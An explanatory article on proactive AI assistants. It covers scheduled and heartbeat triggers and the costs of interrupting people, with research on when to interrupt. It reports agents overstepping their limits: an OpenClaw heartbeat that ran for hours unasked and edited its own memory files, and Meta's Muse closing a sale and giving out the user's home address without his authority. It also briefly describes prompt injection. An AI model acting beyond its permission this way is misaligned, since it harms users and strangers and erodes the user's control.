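# Proactive AI assistants that act at the wrong time or without judgement

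## How a proactive assistant comes to act without being asked

A proactive assistant is an AI agent that can start work or contact someone without a new request from its user. It might read through an inbox overnight, text its user that a television has gone on sale, or answer a stranger's message on the user's behalf. In early 2026, a well-known example was a program that enthusiasts ran on spare computers at home. By December, both Meta and OpenAI were offering such assistants to the general public. People want them because they work unsupervised, but this also means they can do something ordinary at the wrong time, by the wrong means or to the wrong person.

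### From chatbot to agent

An ordinary chatbot takes in text and returns text. It runs on a large language model, a program that has learned from a great deal of writing to produce a fitting continuation of the text it receives. If a user asks a chatbot to move a dentist's appointment, it will explain how or draft the email, while an agent will send the email itself.

The model can be the same in both cases, but the software around it differs. *Work Agents* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026) calls this software the harness. The harness assembles a context consisting of the task, the relevant files or messages, and a record of what has happened so far. The model uses this context to propose an action, such as searching the inbox for an airline's name. The harness runs the search and adds the result to the context, and the loop repeats until the model has nothing further to propose or the harness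 stops it. A tool is anything the harness can do for the model, such as sending mail, running a command or placing a phone call. *Work Agents* counts permissions as part of the task, alongside its objective. This matters because a harness with full access to a mail account can send any email, including many that the user never had in mind.

This loop can run without a person having just asked for something, but for some time most agents still waited for a request. In *A new paradigm of proactive, steerable AI* (2025), Fidji Simo described OpenAI's hope for assistants that would understand a user's goals and pursue them without a prompt. Several products have since started doing this.

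OpenClaw is free software by the developer Peter Steinberger that lets an existing model, such as Anthropic's Claude, freely use a person's computer and messaging accounts. By early February 2026 it had more than 116,000 stars on the code-sharing site GitHub, according to Scientific American's *OpenClaw*. Stars are bookmarks, so they measure interest better than use.

Meta modelled its consumer agent, Muse, on OpenClaw and released it in the United States on 8 September 2026. Each Muse runs on its own machine in the cloud, so it keeps working after the user puts the phone away (Khaleej Times, *Meta launches AI agent 'Muse' that can access other apps*, 2026). Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, told investors that more than 10 million people in the US and Canada set up accounts in the first month and a half (Global News, *Meta’s AI strategy focused on Muse growth as legal challenges dent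 earnings*, 2026). He also said that about a quarter of users use it daily (Asianet Newsable, *Meta’s Muse Hits Over 10M Users Since Launch*).

OpenAI's version is called dots, which are always-on agents inside ChatGPT. Subscribers on more expensive plans got them first, on 29 September 2026, and the cheaper Plus plan followed on 2 December. RTTNews' *OpenAI Expands Dots AI To ChatGPT Plus With New Automation* (2026) reports that ChatGPT as a whole has 1.2 billion weekly users and over 100 million paying subscribers, but those figures show how many people OpenAI could reach with dots, not how many have one. Grok Bot, from Elon Musk's X, has been in beta since August. The Los Angeles Times' *He let Meta’s AI agent sell a keyboard* mentions it briefly and gives no figure for its use.

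Unrequested contact is a large part of what these companies are selling. A Muse with access to its user's email reviews incoming mail and reports anything important, according to Meta's *Muse Now Available in the UK* (2026). Keverenge (2026), in *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent*, describes a launch demonstration in which a dot detects that its user is working through dinner, checks the calendar and suggests two food deliveries with prices. Ortiz (2026), in *Dots opens up*, had been sceptical about agents until a newly created dot began sending observations without further input, and these "honestly amazed" her. One reporter's reaction doesn't measure how useful unprompted messages are, but it does show what a blanket ban on them would lose.

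### Triggers

Something always starts the assistant. That something, the trigger, can be a set time, an outside event or a periodic wake-up.

A user can schedule a task for a set time. Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Dots Run Read-Only Research When Nobody Is Asking* gives the example of a dot that goes through the calendar every morning and reports what is coming. A user can also choose a task that runs whenever a certain event happens, without knowing when that will be. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026) describe automations that start when something changes in a connected app, such as a summary that ChatGPT prepares whenever new information reaches a channel the user has asked it to follow, even at three in the morning.

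With a periodic wake-up, or heartbeat, the user sets an interval and gives the assistant a loose instruction to check whether anything needs doing. The model then decides whether to act and what to do, so neither the task nor the time at which the assistant might find one is set in advance. Both OpenClaw and Hermes, a rival agent made by Nous Research, offer heartbeats. If Hermes is busy through several intervals, it gets a single wake-up afterwards rather than a backlog of them, according to Nous Research's *Session Heartbeats (/heartbeat)*. One kind of trigger can also set off another. In OpenClaw, for example, a background job that finishes can trigger a heartbeat immediately.

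In both systems, the harness delivers the heartbeat to the model as an ordinary user message. The model is therefore still responding to a prompt, but a timer sent it instead of a person. Unlike a message the user typed, the heartbeat doesn't show that the user is awake, wants the task done now, or would find it convenient to get an answer in that window.

### One heartbeat, step by step

The developers of OpenClaw have published its heartbeat settings in detail, so it is possible to follow one from start to finish.

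The timer fires every 30 minutes by default, or every hour with some ways of signing in to Anthropic's models. The harness skips the run without calling the model if the agent is busy with other work, if the user's checklist file exists but is empty, or if the time is outside the "active hours". If the user hasn't set active hours, the harness treats a wake-up at 03:00 like one at 15:00.

Next the harness loads the instructions, which by default are to read the checklist and follow it strictly, not to revive old tasks from earlier conversations, and to reply with a fixed code if nothing needs attention. Unless the user has chosen otherwise, the run takes place inside the main conversation, so the model also receives that conversation's history, which can come to about 100,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process and providers bill for).

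The assistant then checks for anything that needs attention. The sample checklist in the documentation includes a quick scan of the inboxes for anything urgent and, in the daytime, a light check-in if nothing else is pending. The model calls the mail and calendar tools, and their results are added to its context.

The model then decides what to do, with very little guidance. The default prompt gives no test for what "needs attention", and the sample checklist gives none for "urgent". If the model returns the code, the harness discards the reply and the user never learns that anything ran. Any substantial reply counts as an alert. By default, the harness doesn't send alerts anywhere, but the user can choose a destination, and a common setting sends them to the channel the user last wrote from. The model can also use its other tools before it replies, so a heartbeat may change files or send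 mail as well as message the user.

Suzuki Shoten's *OpenClaw Heartbeat Gone Wrong* is a user's account of a heartbeat run that lasted from 02:47 to 05:24 on 29 March 2026, although the checklist held only a template comment. The agent made 19 tool calls, including weather checks and edits to its own memory files, and spent $1.29, when the user had expected about three cents a day. Suzuki Shoten's explanation is that a model takes an empty file to mean "decide for yourself", where a person would take it to mean "do nothing". A second instruction file also contributed by telling the agent not to stop at the all-clear code and to find tasks proactively and carry them out. The agent was following that instruction, though its author presumably hadn't expected it to apply at three in the morning. OpenClaw now skips the run when the checklist is empty. Deleting the checklist doesn't have the same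 effect, because the harness then wakes the model anyway and leaves it to choose what, if anything, needs doing.

### Right action, wrong circumstances

A contextual appropriateness failure is an action that would be acceptable in other circumstances but is wrong because of the time, channel, people or authority involved. The *Scientific American* reporter who tried OpenClaw told his agent to install whatever it needed to make phone calls and to call him when it was ready. It called as he was finishing his article, and he was pleased. The same call would have been a contextual appropriateness failure if the agent had made it unasked in the middle of the night.

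One test for a contextual failure is whether the same action would be acceptable in different circumstances. In September 2026, Matt Robb, a Toronto reviewer of consumer technology, let Muse handle the sale of a keyboard on Facebook Marketplace. The Los Angeles Times reports that the agent struck a deal, gave the buyer Robb's home address and, when the buyer turned up late at night, sent a message saying that Robb was there. Robb knew nothing about any of this. Sellers routinely give out a pickup address once they have agreed to a sale and expect a visitor, so by this test the disclosure was a contextual failure.

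For another item, Muse apparently indicated that Robb would take $100 less than the minimum he had set. This was a task error, since the agent got its assigned task wrong and a different time or recipient would not have fixed it.

Prompt injection and harmful requests can look like contextual failures. In prompt injection, someone hides text in an email or a web page in the hope that the model will obey it, for example by forwarding the user's bank statements. The action serves the attacker, and the defence is to stop untrusted text from steering the agent. A contextual failure needs no attacker. A harmful request comes from the user, who might ask the assistant to keep messaging a former partner from new accounts. The assistant understands what the user wants and should refuse. In a contextual failure, the assistant has typically done something the user would have turned down if asked, or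 something that another person affected by it had good reason to resent.

Some cases fall between these categories. Suppose a forged email at 02:40 reports that an airline has cancelled a flight, and the assistant phones its sleeping user. If the call would have been right for a genuine cancellation, the mistake was to believe the email rather than to call at that hour. Classifying the failure correctly matters because different failures need very different fixes. A more capable model will make fewer task errors, but it may still wake someone at the wrong moment if it cannot tell whether they are asleep or would mind being woken.

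### Five decisions in one act

Any proactive act involves deciding whether to act, when, through which channel, on whose authority and who bears the burden. When a person types a request, they have already settled most of these questions. When a scheduled heartbeat wakes the assistant instead, these decisions are made separately, often by different parts of the system and at different times.

Whether the assistant acts depends on how the model interprets a phrase like "needs attention". The timer largely determines when it acts, because the alert goes out right after the run that produced it. The channel may not be anyone's choice. If alerts are set to go to the last channel used, a user who last wrote from a work chat will get news about a medical appointment there. The authority to act often comes from a choice the user made long before. In Muse, every purchase needs fresh approval, but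 for other tasks Meta lets users permit steps in advance and choose how long the permission lasts. Someone who gives that permission in September may not be thinking of the message it will allow in November. The advice on cost in OpenClaw's documentation covers the bill for running the model, not harms such as lost sleep or a stranger's wasted trip across town.

An assistant can get four of these right and still fail on the fifth. Muse was right to answer Robb's buyer, and it replied promptly through the channel the buyer had used. But it didn't have the authority to close the deal or give out the address, at least as Robb understood the arrangement.

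### The cancelled flight

An invented case can illustrate all five decisions. At 02:40, an airline emails a passenger that it has cancelled their flight. The passenger is asleep at home with a phone beside the bed. Their assistant can read the email and their calendar, which shows a meeting at the destination later that day with two people from another company. It can also send messages, place calls and use the passenger's airline account, which has a saved payment card.

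The assistant can leave a note for the morning, send a message, phone, rebook, write to the people the user was going to meet, or combine these. The case has two versions, which differ only in the flight and alarm times. In one, the flight was due to leave at 06:30 and the user has set an alarm for 04:00. In the other, the flight was due to leave at 15:00 and the alarm is set for 07:00.

The trigger affects how soon the assistant learns of the cancellation. An assistant that starts on incoming mail finds out at 02:40, and one with a half-hourly heartbeat finds out by 03:10. If the user has protected their sleep by restricting the heartbeat to between 09:00 and 22:00, the hours in one of OpenClaw's own sample configurations, the assistant can't read the mail at night or ring about it. It finds the cancellation at 09:00, two and a half hours after the earlier departure and six hours before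 the later one.

The options also have different consequences. A note won't wake the user, and a message may, depending on how they have set up their phone. A call is meant to wake them. Rebooking wakes nobody but commits the user's money to a flight they have not chosen. Writing to the two people at the other company tells them about the user's travel and, at that hour, may wake them too. Most people would probably forgive the call if the plane was due out at 06:30, but few would if it was due out at 15:00, even though the assistant would have read the same email and dialled the same number.

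## When an interruption is worth its cost

An interruption is any contact that demands a person's attention when they did not ask for it. An assistant that reads about the cancelled flight at 02:40 has to decide whether to phone its user, who may or may not want the call. A standard method from decision theory is to multiply the value of each possible outcome by its probability, add up the results for each option, and choose the option with the highest total.

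*Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999), by Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, examines when software that can start things on its own should interrupt the user. Its test case was LookOut, a program that ran within the Outlook mail system. When the user opened an email, LookOut estimated from the text how likely they were to want to schedule something. Based on that estimate, it did nothing, asked the user, or opened the calendar and filled in a draft appointment. It learned to make the estimate from about 1,000 messages, half of them relevant to the calendar.

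### The threshold

There are four possible outcomes, since the user may or may not want the action and the assistant may or may not take it. Horvitz gives each outcome a value, but only two differences between these values affect whether the assistant should act. The gain, G, is how much better off a user who wants the action is if the assistant takes it. The loss, L, is how much worse off a user who doesn't want the action is if the assistant takes it anyway. G already subtracts any harm to a user who wants the action, such as the sleep lost to a welcome phone call at night.

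If p is the probability that the user wants the action, acting brings an expected gain of p × G and an expected loss of (1 − p) × L. Acting is the better choice when

p × G > (1 − p) × L

Moving the terms with p to one side gives p × (L + G) > L, and so

p > L / (L + G)

If a mistaken interruption would do as much harm as a useful one would do good, the assistant should interrupt when it is more than 50% sure that doing so will help. If the harm would be nine times the benefit, it needs to be more than 90% sure. Only the ratio of harm to benefit matters, so both can be measured in dollars, minutes of sleep or points on an arbitrary scale.

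How sure an assistant should be that the user wants help before acting depends on the circumstances. Horvitz points out that unwanted help does more harm to someone concentrating hard on another task, which raises the threshold for acting, while a user in a hurry loses more when help fails to arrive, which lowers it. The same action can therefore be right at one time and wrong at another, even if the user is equally likely to want it.

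### The cancelled flight in figures

These figures are illustrative. Let L, the harm of waking someone who would rather have slept, be 20. If G is 100 for the 06:30 departure, the threshold is 20/120, or about 0.17. If G is 10 for the 15:00 departure, the threshold is 20/30, or about 0.67. An assistant that puts the probability at 0.5 in both cases should phone about the early flight but not the later one.

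G has to be measured against telling the user at the next good moment. It is easy to compare the call with never telling them instead, which makes G too large. A passenger who never hears that the 15:00 flight is cancelled travels to the airport for nothing and misses the meeting. If avoiding that is worth 100, the threshold falls to 0.17 and the call looks reasonable. But the user's alarm goes off at 07:00, eight hours before departure, and a silent note will be waiting for them. The call only gets them the news four hours and twenty minutes sooner, which might mean a better choice of seats.

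The same test applies to the early flight. That user's alarm is set for 04:00, so a call at 02:40 gives the user 80 more minutes. If the only replacement that arrives in time leaves at 05:15 from an airport an hour away, those 80 minutes may save the trip, and 100 is a reasonable value for G. If the next available flight leaves at noon and is half empty, G might be 5, the threshold rises to 0.8, and the assistant should probably let the user sleep. The assistant can look up the alternatives without waking anyone, so it should do that before deciding whether to call.

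### Asking as a third option

LookOut could also ask before acting. A question is usually a little worse than immediate action for a user who wants the action, because they have to read and answer it, but usually much better for a user who doesn't, because they have nothing to undo. Horvitz shows that adding this option creates two thresholds, instead of one, for the probability that the user wants the action. The system should stay silent below the lower threshold, act above the upper one, and ask in between.

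Suppose the passenger is awake and the assistant is considering whether to rebook them on a particular flight. Let the gain be 100 if they want it and the loss 60 if they don't, since the airline may charge to change it back. If the assistant can't ask, it should rebook when the probability that they want the flight is above 60/160, or about 0.38. Now suppose it can ask, with a gain of 95 if they want the flight and a loss of 2 if they don't. Asking is better than doing nothing when the probability is above 2/97, or about 0.02. Rebooking without asking gains 5 more than asking if the passenger wants the flight and loses 58 more if they don't, so it is better than asking only above 58/63, or about 0.92. The assistant should therefore ask when the probability is between about 0.02 and 0.92.

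At 02:40, asking means waking the user. If that cuts the willing user's gain to 75 and raises the unwilling user's loss to 20, asking is best only when the probability that the user is willing is between about 0.21 and 0.62. Above that range, rebooking without asking has the higher expected value, but it is acceptable only if the user has authorised it. If the threshold for asking is as low as 0.02, an assistant could pester its user all day, which is one reason to cap the number of questions.

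### Holding a message until a better moment

An assistant can also wait before interrupting. LookOut delayed its offers to give the user time to read, and waited longer after longer emails. In the same year, *Attention-Sensitive Alerting*, by Horvitz, Jacobs and Hovel, extended the approach to alerts about email, weighing the downside of delaying each alert against the disruption of interrupting the user.

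Bounded deferral is a simple policy of this kind. If the user is busy when a message arrives, the system holds it until they are free or a fixed maximum wait has passed. *Balancing Awareness and Interruption* (Horvitz, Apacible and Subramani, 2005) examined how long people would have to wait, using 4,803 busy spells recorded from 113 colleagues over three working days. Each person had their own rules for what counted as busy, such as talking near the computer or having a certain program open. The average spell lasted 43 seconds, and the great majority ended within a minute or two.

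They then used logs to work out how deferring a week of email alerts by up to four minutes would have affected two of these colleagues. Alerts arriving at busy times would have fallen from 20 to 4 for one person and from 80 to none for the other. Neither person actually received deferred alerts, so the result doesn't show whether they would have liked the delays, but it does suggest that office workers can avoid many interruptions by accepting very short delays.

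Achloptas and Horvitz's *Principles of Bounded Deferral for Balancing Information Awareness with Interruption* derives the maximum time to wait before interrupting someone busy. Let c be the cost of the interruption, and suppose the chance that the person becomes free in the next minute is always λ. Waiting another minute loses some of the message's value but has a chance λ of avoiding c, so it is generally worth waiting while the loss per minute is below λ × c. With c at 20 and λ at 0.1, the loss must be below 2 per minute. For a message that loses value slowly and then quickly, as news does near a deadline, the best policy is either to wait until the loss speeds up or to wait for a free moment however long it takes. The paper compares the total expected cost of each to see which is better.

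These results do not apply to someone who is asleep. With a four-minute limit on the cancelled-flight call, the phone would ring at 02:44, but the chance that the user becomes free stays close to zero until the alarm goes off. The limit has to be based on the message's deadline, such as the latest time the user could leave for the 05:15 flight.

### Four ways to deliver an interruption

Bounded deferral is one answer to the question of who decides when an interruption reaches the person. *Coordinating the Interruption of People in Human-Computer Interaction* (McFarlane, 1999) distinguishes four methods. An immediate interruption arrives at once and requires attention right away, like a ringing phone. In a negotiated interruption, the system signals that something is waiting and the person chooses when to deal with it, as with a badge on an app. In a mediated interruption, an intermediary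 judges when to let the message through. A scheduled interruption comes at an agreed time, like a morning briefing. Bounded deferral is a form of mediated interruption with a time limit that guarantees delivery.

McFarlane compared four methods of interruption with 36 people who played a video game in which they moved stretcher-bearers to catch characters jumping from a building. Matching puzzles interrupted the players, and the game kept running out of sight while they solved each one. In the immediate version, the puzzle replaced the game as soon as it came up. In the negotiated version, it flashed briefly and then waited for the player to open it. The mediated version held puzzles until few characters were in the air, and the scheduled version released them every 25 seconds.

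Players saved the most characters when they could negotiate interruptions, but they put off the puzzles and left more of them undone. With immediate delivery, they solved the puzzles soonest but made more mistakes and did worse at the game. Scheduled delivery required the fewest switches between tasks but did badly on most other measures, and mediated delivery was middling throughout. The fuller account, *Comparison of Four Primary Methods for Coordinating the Interruption of People in Human–Computer Interaction* (McFarlane, 2002), recommends negotiation except where small delays are critical, when immediate delivery is best. It also reports that 17 of the 36 players preferred negotiation and the rest were divided among the other three methods, so a single default will annoy many people.

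The mediator in that experiment only counted falling characters. A proactive assistant is a far more capable mediator, but the user has to check its judgement. Negotiation works only if the person notices the announcement. If the user is asleep until 07:00, a silent badge that appears at 02:40 won't reach them before then.

### Estimating the probability without a language model

Applying the threshold requires an estimate of p, and the assistant may need a new one every few seconds. In *Do Proactive Agents Need an LLM to Decide When to Act?*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether a program much smaller than a language model could supply it. They represent a person's activity as a graph that links each event, such as opening a file, to the files, applications, web pages and searches involved. A small neural network uses the graph to estimate the probability that this is a moment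 to help and to rank the items that the help should concern. A language model writes a suggestion only if the probability is at least 0.5.

They tested this trigger on ProactiveAgent, a collection of real and simulated desktop activity. They measured accuracy as the chance that the trigger scores an event where help is needed above one where it isn't, so guessing would score 0.5. The graph model reached 0.738, and the best language model 0.668. The graph model took about 11 milliseconds per event on a server. Two language models that gave a yes-or-no answer took 40 and 79 milliseconds, and one that wrote out a whole suggestion first took almost four seconds. They also used the graph design on FingerTip-20K, a set of mobile phone records, but the task there was to predict what the user intended to do, not whether to interrupt. It matched the user's intention 26.5% of the time, compared with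 26.0% for the best earlier system.

The speed advantage is convincing. The accuracy result is narrower, because the language models tested as triggers were small, with at most 8 billion parameters, and a leading model might have done better. Liu and colleagues also attached the graph model to 14 language models, including several from OpenAI and Anthropic. This raised the quality of suggestions by an average of 16.7 points on F1, a score out of 100 that rewards catching the right moments and penalises bad suggestions. Better timing accounted for only a small part of that gain, since the score fell by just 3.2 points when they let the language model speak at every event and kept everything else the same.

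The rates that Liu and colleagues report also imply that the trigger fires on roughly four in five test events, although only about a quarter of them require a suggestion and silence would be fine for about half. A cut-off of 0.5 gives a needless interruption the same weight as a missed chance to help. That may be tolerable for a suggestion in the corner of a screen, but it would be a poor setting for a phone call. The data also come from people using their devices, so they can't show how well the trigger would work when the user is asleep and produces no activity to read.

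### Knowing the losses

The rule needs a value for L, but there is no standard way to put a number on lost sleep. The assistant may also not know the most important fact, such as that the user was up until 2 a.m. with a sick child.

One reply is that people can supply the values. LookOut came with defaults that users could change, and those who didn't want to think about costs could set the two thresholds directly. Achloptas and Horvitz describe asking people what they would pay to avoid an alert in different situations. A system can also learn the values. Horvitz and Apacible built models that estimate the cost of interrupting someone from their computer activity, their calendar, and the sights and sounds of their office. That work concerned office life, though, and knowing what someone would pay to avoid an alert at their desk is little help in estimating what they would pay to avoid a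 call at night.

Rough values are often enough. With L at 20, the threshold is 0.25 if G is 60 and about 0.13 if G is 140, so an assistant that puts p at 0.5 should make the call in either case. Precision matters only when p is close to the threshold, where the expected difference between calling and waiting is small. A tenfold error can change the decision, though, and the right value for someone who badly needs their sleep could easily differ that much from the default.

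### Trusting the probability

An assistant's probabilities are calibrated if the things it rates at 0.3 turn out to be true about 30% of the time. Suppose they are true only 10% of the time. The assistant will phone about the early flight, because 0.3 is above the break-even probability of 0.17, but the true expected value of the call is 0.1 × 100 − 0.9 × 20 = −8.

*PRISM* (Fu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) adapts the rule to language-model agents, using the probability that the user needs help and the probability that they would accept it. The more likely it is that the user needs help, the lower the probability of acceptance the agent requires before it speaks. When the need is certain, the threshold is L / (L + G) again. The rule did badly in one test with uncalibrated estimates of need, where a threshold calculated from the costs scored 46.8 on F1 and a plain cut-off of 0.5 scored 80.7. A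 cautious threshold is bound to miss more chances to help, and F1 doesn't measure the costs it is meant to avoid. But the share of suggestions that were unwanted also rose, from 28% to 40%, when a cautious threshold should have reduced it.

Calibration can be improved. Fu and colleagues trained a model to make better estimates and gave it a second, slower look at borderline cases. The complete system scored 86.6, and 23% of its suggestions were unwanted. Liu and colleagues tried a simpler correction that pulls every probability towards 0.5. This correction reduced the average gap between predicted and actual rates from 0.34 to 0.23, which is still large. It changed no decisions at their cut-off of 0.5, but it would at other thresholds. For example, a score of 0.9 becomes about 0.66, which is just too low to justify a call about the afternoon flight.

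Calculating when to interrupt requires plenty of examples. An assistant can learn from thousands of accepted and dismissed suggestions, but it might phone its user at night only twice a year, and it will have even less evidence for judging whether an unanswered message means something is wrong. For rare and disruptive acts, a fixed rule that the user has chosen is probably safer than a calculated threshold.

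### Counting interruptions one at a time

Applying the threshold to each interruption separately ignores their combined effect. Ten messages could each pass the test and together ruin an evening. They may also teach the user to mute the assistant, and then an important call won't get through. The threshold can also be too strict, because once the user is awake and holding the phone, a second piece of news disturbs them very little.

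The simplest fix is to make L depend on earlier interruptions. If L is 20 for the first call of the night and rises by 20 with each further call, it is 60 for the third. With a gain of 100, the threshold for that third call is about 0.38 instead of 0.17. Combining several messages into one also helps, because the user is interrupted only once.

Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Proactive Service Agents*, treat the whole series of choices about when to contact the user as one problem, in which each contact changes the user's later state and the assistant never observes that state directly. Waiting then has value, because the assistant can still speak later with better information but can't take back an interruption. This is the right way to think about the problem, but it is hard to compute, and Tang and colleagues offer it as a way to analyze the problem without assuming that existing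 systems solve it. They also warn that accuracy on recorded data alone does not predict whether people will benefit from using an assistant. A recording cannot show how the user would have behaved after a different series of interruptions. In practice, a cost that rises with each contact is a reasonable approximation.

### When one person gains and another pays

So far, the person who benefits from an interruption has also been the one it disturbs. But if the assistant writes to the two people at the other company at 02:40, the user may benefit while two strangers lose sleep. The assistant's maker may benefit too, if its income depends on how much people use the product, but the assistant shouldn't count that benefit when it makes a decision on the user's behalf. Tang and colleagues count only benefits that the user would endorse or that the people sharing a task have in common.

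The calculation can also include other people's losses. Unlike L, these occur whether or not the user wanted the message sent, since the strangers lose sleep either way. If T is their total loss, the condition becomes p > (L + T) / (L + G). With L at 20, G at 100 and a loss of 20 for each of the two strangers, the threshold rises from 0.17 to 0.5.

This makes the assistant more considerate, but a large enough gain for the user can still outweigh any harm to a stranger, whose losses the assistant can only guess. The alternative is to rule out some actions before weighing gains against harms. Tang and colleagues do this for permission. Their assistant keeps a record of what the user has verifiably agreed to and doesn't consider any action outside it, however high its expected value. That protects the user from an assistant that exceeds its authority, but it doesn't protect the two people at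 the other company, because the record covers only the user's permission.

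## Good and bad moments to interrupt

The harm that an unwanted interruption does, L in the calculation above, changes from minute to minute. A parent who barely notices a call while the kettle boils may be furious about the same call ten minutes later, when the baby has almost fallen asleep. Interruptibility is how little an interruption harms a person at a given moment, so it is high when L is small.

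An assistant needs to interrupt at a moment when the person can spare the attention and the message is useful. Someone looking out of a train window is easy to interrupt but may have no use for a restaurant suggestion until they arrive. Studies of timing often measure only one of these two conditions.

### Breakpoints

A breakpoint is a natural boundary between two pieces of activity, such as the pause between sending one email and opening the next. In the middle of a task, people hold details in mind that an interruption can make them forget, such as which figure they were about to type. When they finish, they can let those details go. Bailey and Konstan (2006) reason that the gap before they start the next task should therefore be a good time to interrupt.

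Most tasks contain smaller tasks, though, so there are many boundaries to choose from (Iqbal, 2005). Researchers distinguish coarse breakpoints between large units, such as opening the mail program and copying text from a message, from fine breakpoints between small steps, such as typing a username and typing a password.

In *If Not Now, When?* (2004), Adamczyk and Bailey tested whether people's own sense of these boundaries predicts good moments to interrupt. They showed 25 people screen recordings of three computer tasks and asked them to note the boundaries. Agreement ranged from 60% to 80%. Adamczyk and Bailey predicted that the best moments would be at boundaries most people had noted, and the worst in the middle of small steps that people had divided up differently.

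Sixteen students then did the tasks, which were correcting a document, summarising a short film clip and finding an academic publication online. An experimenter watched each student's screen from another computer and triggered a full-screen pop-up at a predicted best moment, a predicted worst moment, a random moment or not at all. The pop-up showed a paragraph of news, and the student had to pick a headline for it. In the editing task, the predicted best moment was just after a correction and the predicted worst was during one.

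Students rated their annoyance 56% higher when interrupted at the worst moments than at the best, and their frustration 49% higher. They also rated the software 43% more respectful of their task at the best moments. Timing had no measurable effect on how long the tasks took or how quickly students got back to them, although the log recorded only whole seconds.

The advantage of the best moments over random ones is less certain. Annoyance was 43% higher at random moments, but with only 16 students, the only statistically significant difference was in how rushed they felt. This is the relevant comparison for an assistant that interrupts on a timer, regardless of what the user is doing. In the film task, the worst-moment pop-up also covered the clip the student was trying to watch, so part of the annoyance may have come from the blocked screen.

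### Working faster under more stress

People can work faster when interrupted and still be worse off. In *The Cost of Interrupted Work*, Mark, Gudith and Klocke (2008) asked 48 people, mostly German university students, to play a personnel manager answering emails after a holiday. Each person did three rounds of 12 emails. In two of them, a "supervisor" interrupted with a question about once every two minutes, by phone for half the participants and by instant message for the rest. The questions were about the manager's job in one round and unrelated matters in the other, such as how many hot dogs to order for 240 employees.

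A round took 22.8 minutes without interruptions and 20.3 or 20.6 minutes with them, not counting the time spent on the interruptions. Emails written with interruptions were slightly shorter but just as polite, and they contained no more errors. On a 20-point scale, however, average stress rose from 6.9 to more than 9, and frustration from 4.7 to about 6.5. Mark and colleagues suggest that people speed up to make up for the time they expect to lose.

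If that is right, a company that judges its assistant by how much work users get done could see that measure improve while users become more stressed. Messages about the user's current work may not be harmless either, since questions about the job caused as much stress as unrelated questions about hot dogs.

Studies disagree about how interruptions affect speed and stress. Contrary to Mark and colleagues, Marsh (2010), in *Single And Multiple Interruptions Increase Task Performance Time*, found that interruptions lengthened task times and had no effect on stress. Powers (2019), in *Examining the Effects of Interruptions at Different Breakpoints and Frequencies*, attributes such conflicts partly to differences in when the interruptions arrive. Mark and colleagues interrupted people at a fixed rate, so their experiment measures the effect of frequent interruptions, not of choosing good moments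 for them.

### Interrupting developers at work

Software developers are convenient to study because their tools record some of the breakpoints in their work. For example, the editing program can detect when a developer commits code, which means saving a set of changes to the project's history, usually after finishing a piece of work. *Need Help?* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) found benefits from unprompted suggestions in a randomised experiment with programmers. *Developer Interaction Patterns with Proactive AI* (Kuo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) looked at how developers respond to such suggestions in their everyday work.

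For five days, 15 professional developers used an assistant that offered to improve their code. It made an offer after a developer committed code, declined an edit the AI had proposed, or gave the AI an unclear instruction. It made 229 offers over 5,732 recorded interaction points. Each appeared as a small notice that the developer could open, dismiss or ignore.

Developers opened 52% of the 155 offers that followed a commit. They opened 31% of the 39 that followed a declined edit, and dismissed 62%. After an unclear instruction, they opened 46% of 35 offers, dismissed 23% and ignored 31%. One developer described being "still in the mindset of wanting to submit good code" after a commit. Another said the offers after a declined edit felt "like advertisement". Opening an offer did not mean accepting the change. Only 27% of participants rated the suggestions as reliable.

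This fits the laboratory evidence for breakpoints, but timing may not be the whole explanation. Someone who has just declined an edit may object to the AI's persistence more than to the moment. The offers also differed in content, since only those after a commit were reviews of finished work. Unclear instructions tend to come early in a task, yet developers opened the offers that followed them almost as often as those after a commit. The gap was six percentage points, which could easily be chance with only 35 offers. Isolating the effect of timing would require the assistant to make the same kind of offer at random moments. Use also fell from 18 machines to 8 over the five days, so the later results come mainly from people who had chosen to keep using the assistant.

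### Help that comes too soon

A good moment to interrupt may pass quickly when the user is away from a desk. *ProAgent* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes an assistant for smart glasses that uses a camera, sound, motion and location to offer help, such as the next bus time as the wearer reaches a stop. Participants marked the period in which they would accept help in recorded situations, and it averaged 2.8 minutes. An assistant that wakes every 30 minutes would land in a window of that length about one time in eleven. A fixed schedule like this can therefore work for checking tomorrow's calendar, but it will usually miss the chance to help with what the user is doing now.

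Twenty people rated the help that the system generated from these recordings. More than 85% agreed that the timing was appropriate, and 75% said that the help was not intrusive, while the rest were neutral. However, they were judging recorded situations, and the assistant wasn't interrupting their own meals or conversations, so the ratings are better evidence that the timing made sense than that people would have welcomed the interruptions.

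Help can also arrive before someone has finished thinking. In *Controlling Proactive Multimodal AI*, Khan, Ali and Huang (2026) asked 16 people to explore a public dashboard on fatal police use of force in the United States while thinking aloud. An assistant called SpotMe tracked their screen, speech and mouse. Every 15 seconds, it decided whether to stay silent, ask if they wanted help, or give help directly.

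One participant felt "pressure" and self-consciousness when SpotMe responded to a thought that was still forming, and another felt that it was "a step ahead of me". SpotMe took about 13 seconds on average to decide, so even delayed help could make people feel hurried. Software can detect when an edit ends, but often nothing on the screen shows that someone has finished a thought.

The overall ratings show little of this problem, since 13 of the 16 participants agreed that SpotMe generally intervened at appropriate moments. A user can be satisfied with an assistant on the whole and still find some of its interruptions unpleasant, so researchers also need to ask about individual interruptions.

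People find these judgements difficult too. In an earlier round with 14 participants, a researcher secretly played the assistant, watching the screen and listening live. Participants responded positively to only 38 of 70 unprompted messages, even though the researcher had studied the dashboard beforehand. Bad timing was only one of the reasons the other messages failed.

### How well models find the moment

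Three benchmarks published in 2026 use recordings to test whether AI models can choose the moment themselves.

Tang, Tang and colleagues (2026) collected more than 500 hours of real computer use, mainly from students, for *ProAgentBench*. The model is given the last five minutes of activity and must decide whether the user needs help now. The correct answer is yes when the user turned to an AI model, and no at similar moments when they didn't. The reported rates imply that about half the correct answers are yes, so guessing would score around 50%.

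DeepSeek-V3.2 had the highest accuracy of the models given only instructions, at 64.4%. A small Llama model reached 74.0% after training on 741 real examples, but only 62.1% after training on the same number of artificial ones. This suggests that artificial examples are a poor substitute for records of what people actually do.

The models' usual mistake was offering help too often. GPT-4o-mini identified 96% of the moments when users sought help, but only 53% of its offers were correct, which means it recommended helping about nine times in ten. Asking models to reason step by step sometimes made this worse, because their reasoning turned to possible future problems instead of what the user needed at the time. The models tested were small or are now fairly old, so current ones may do better.

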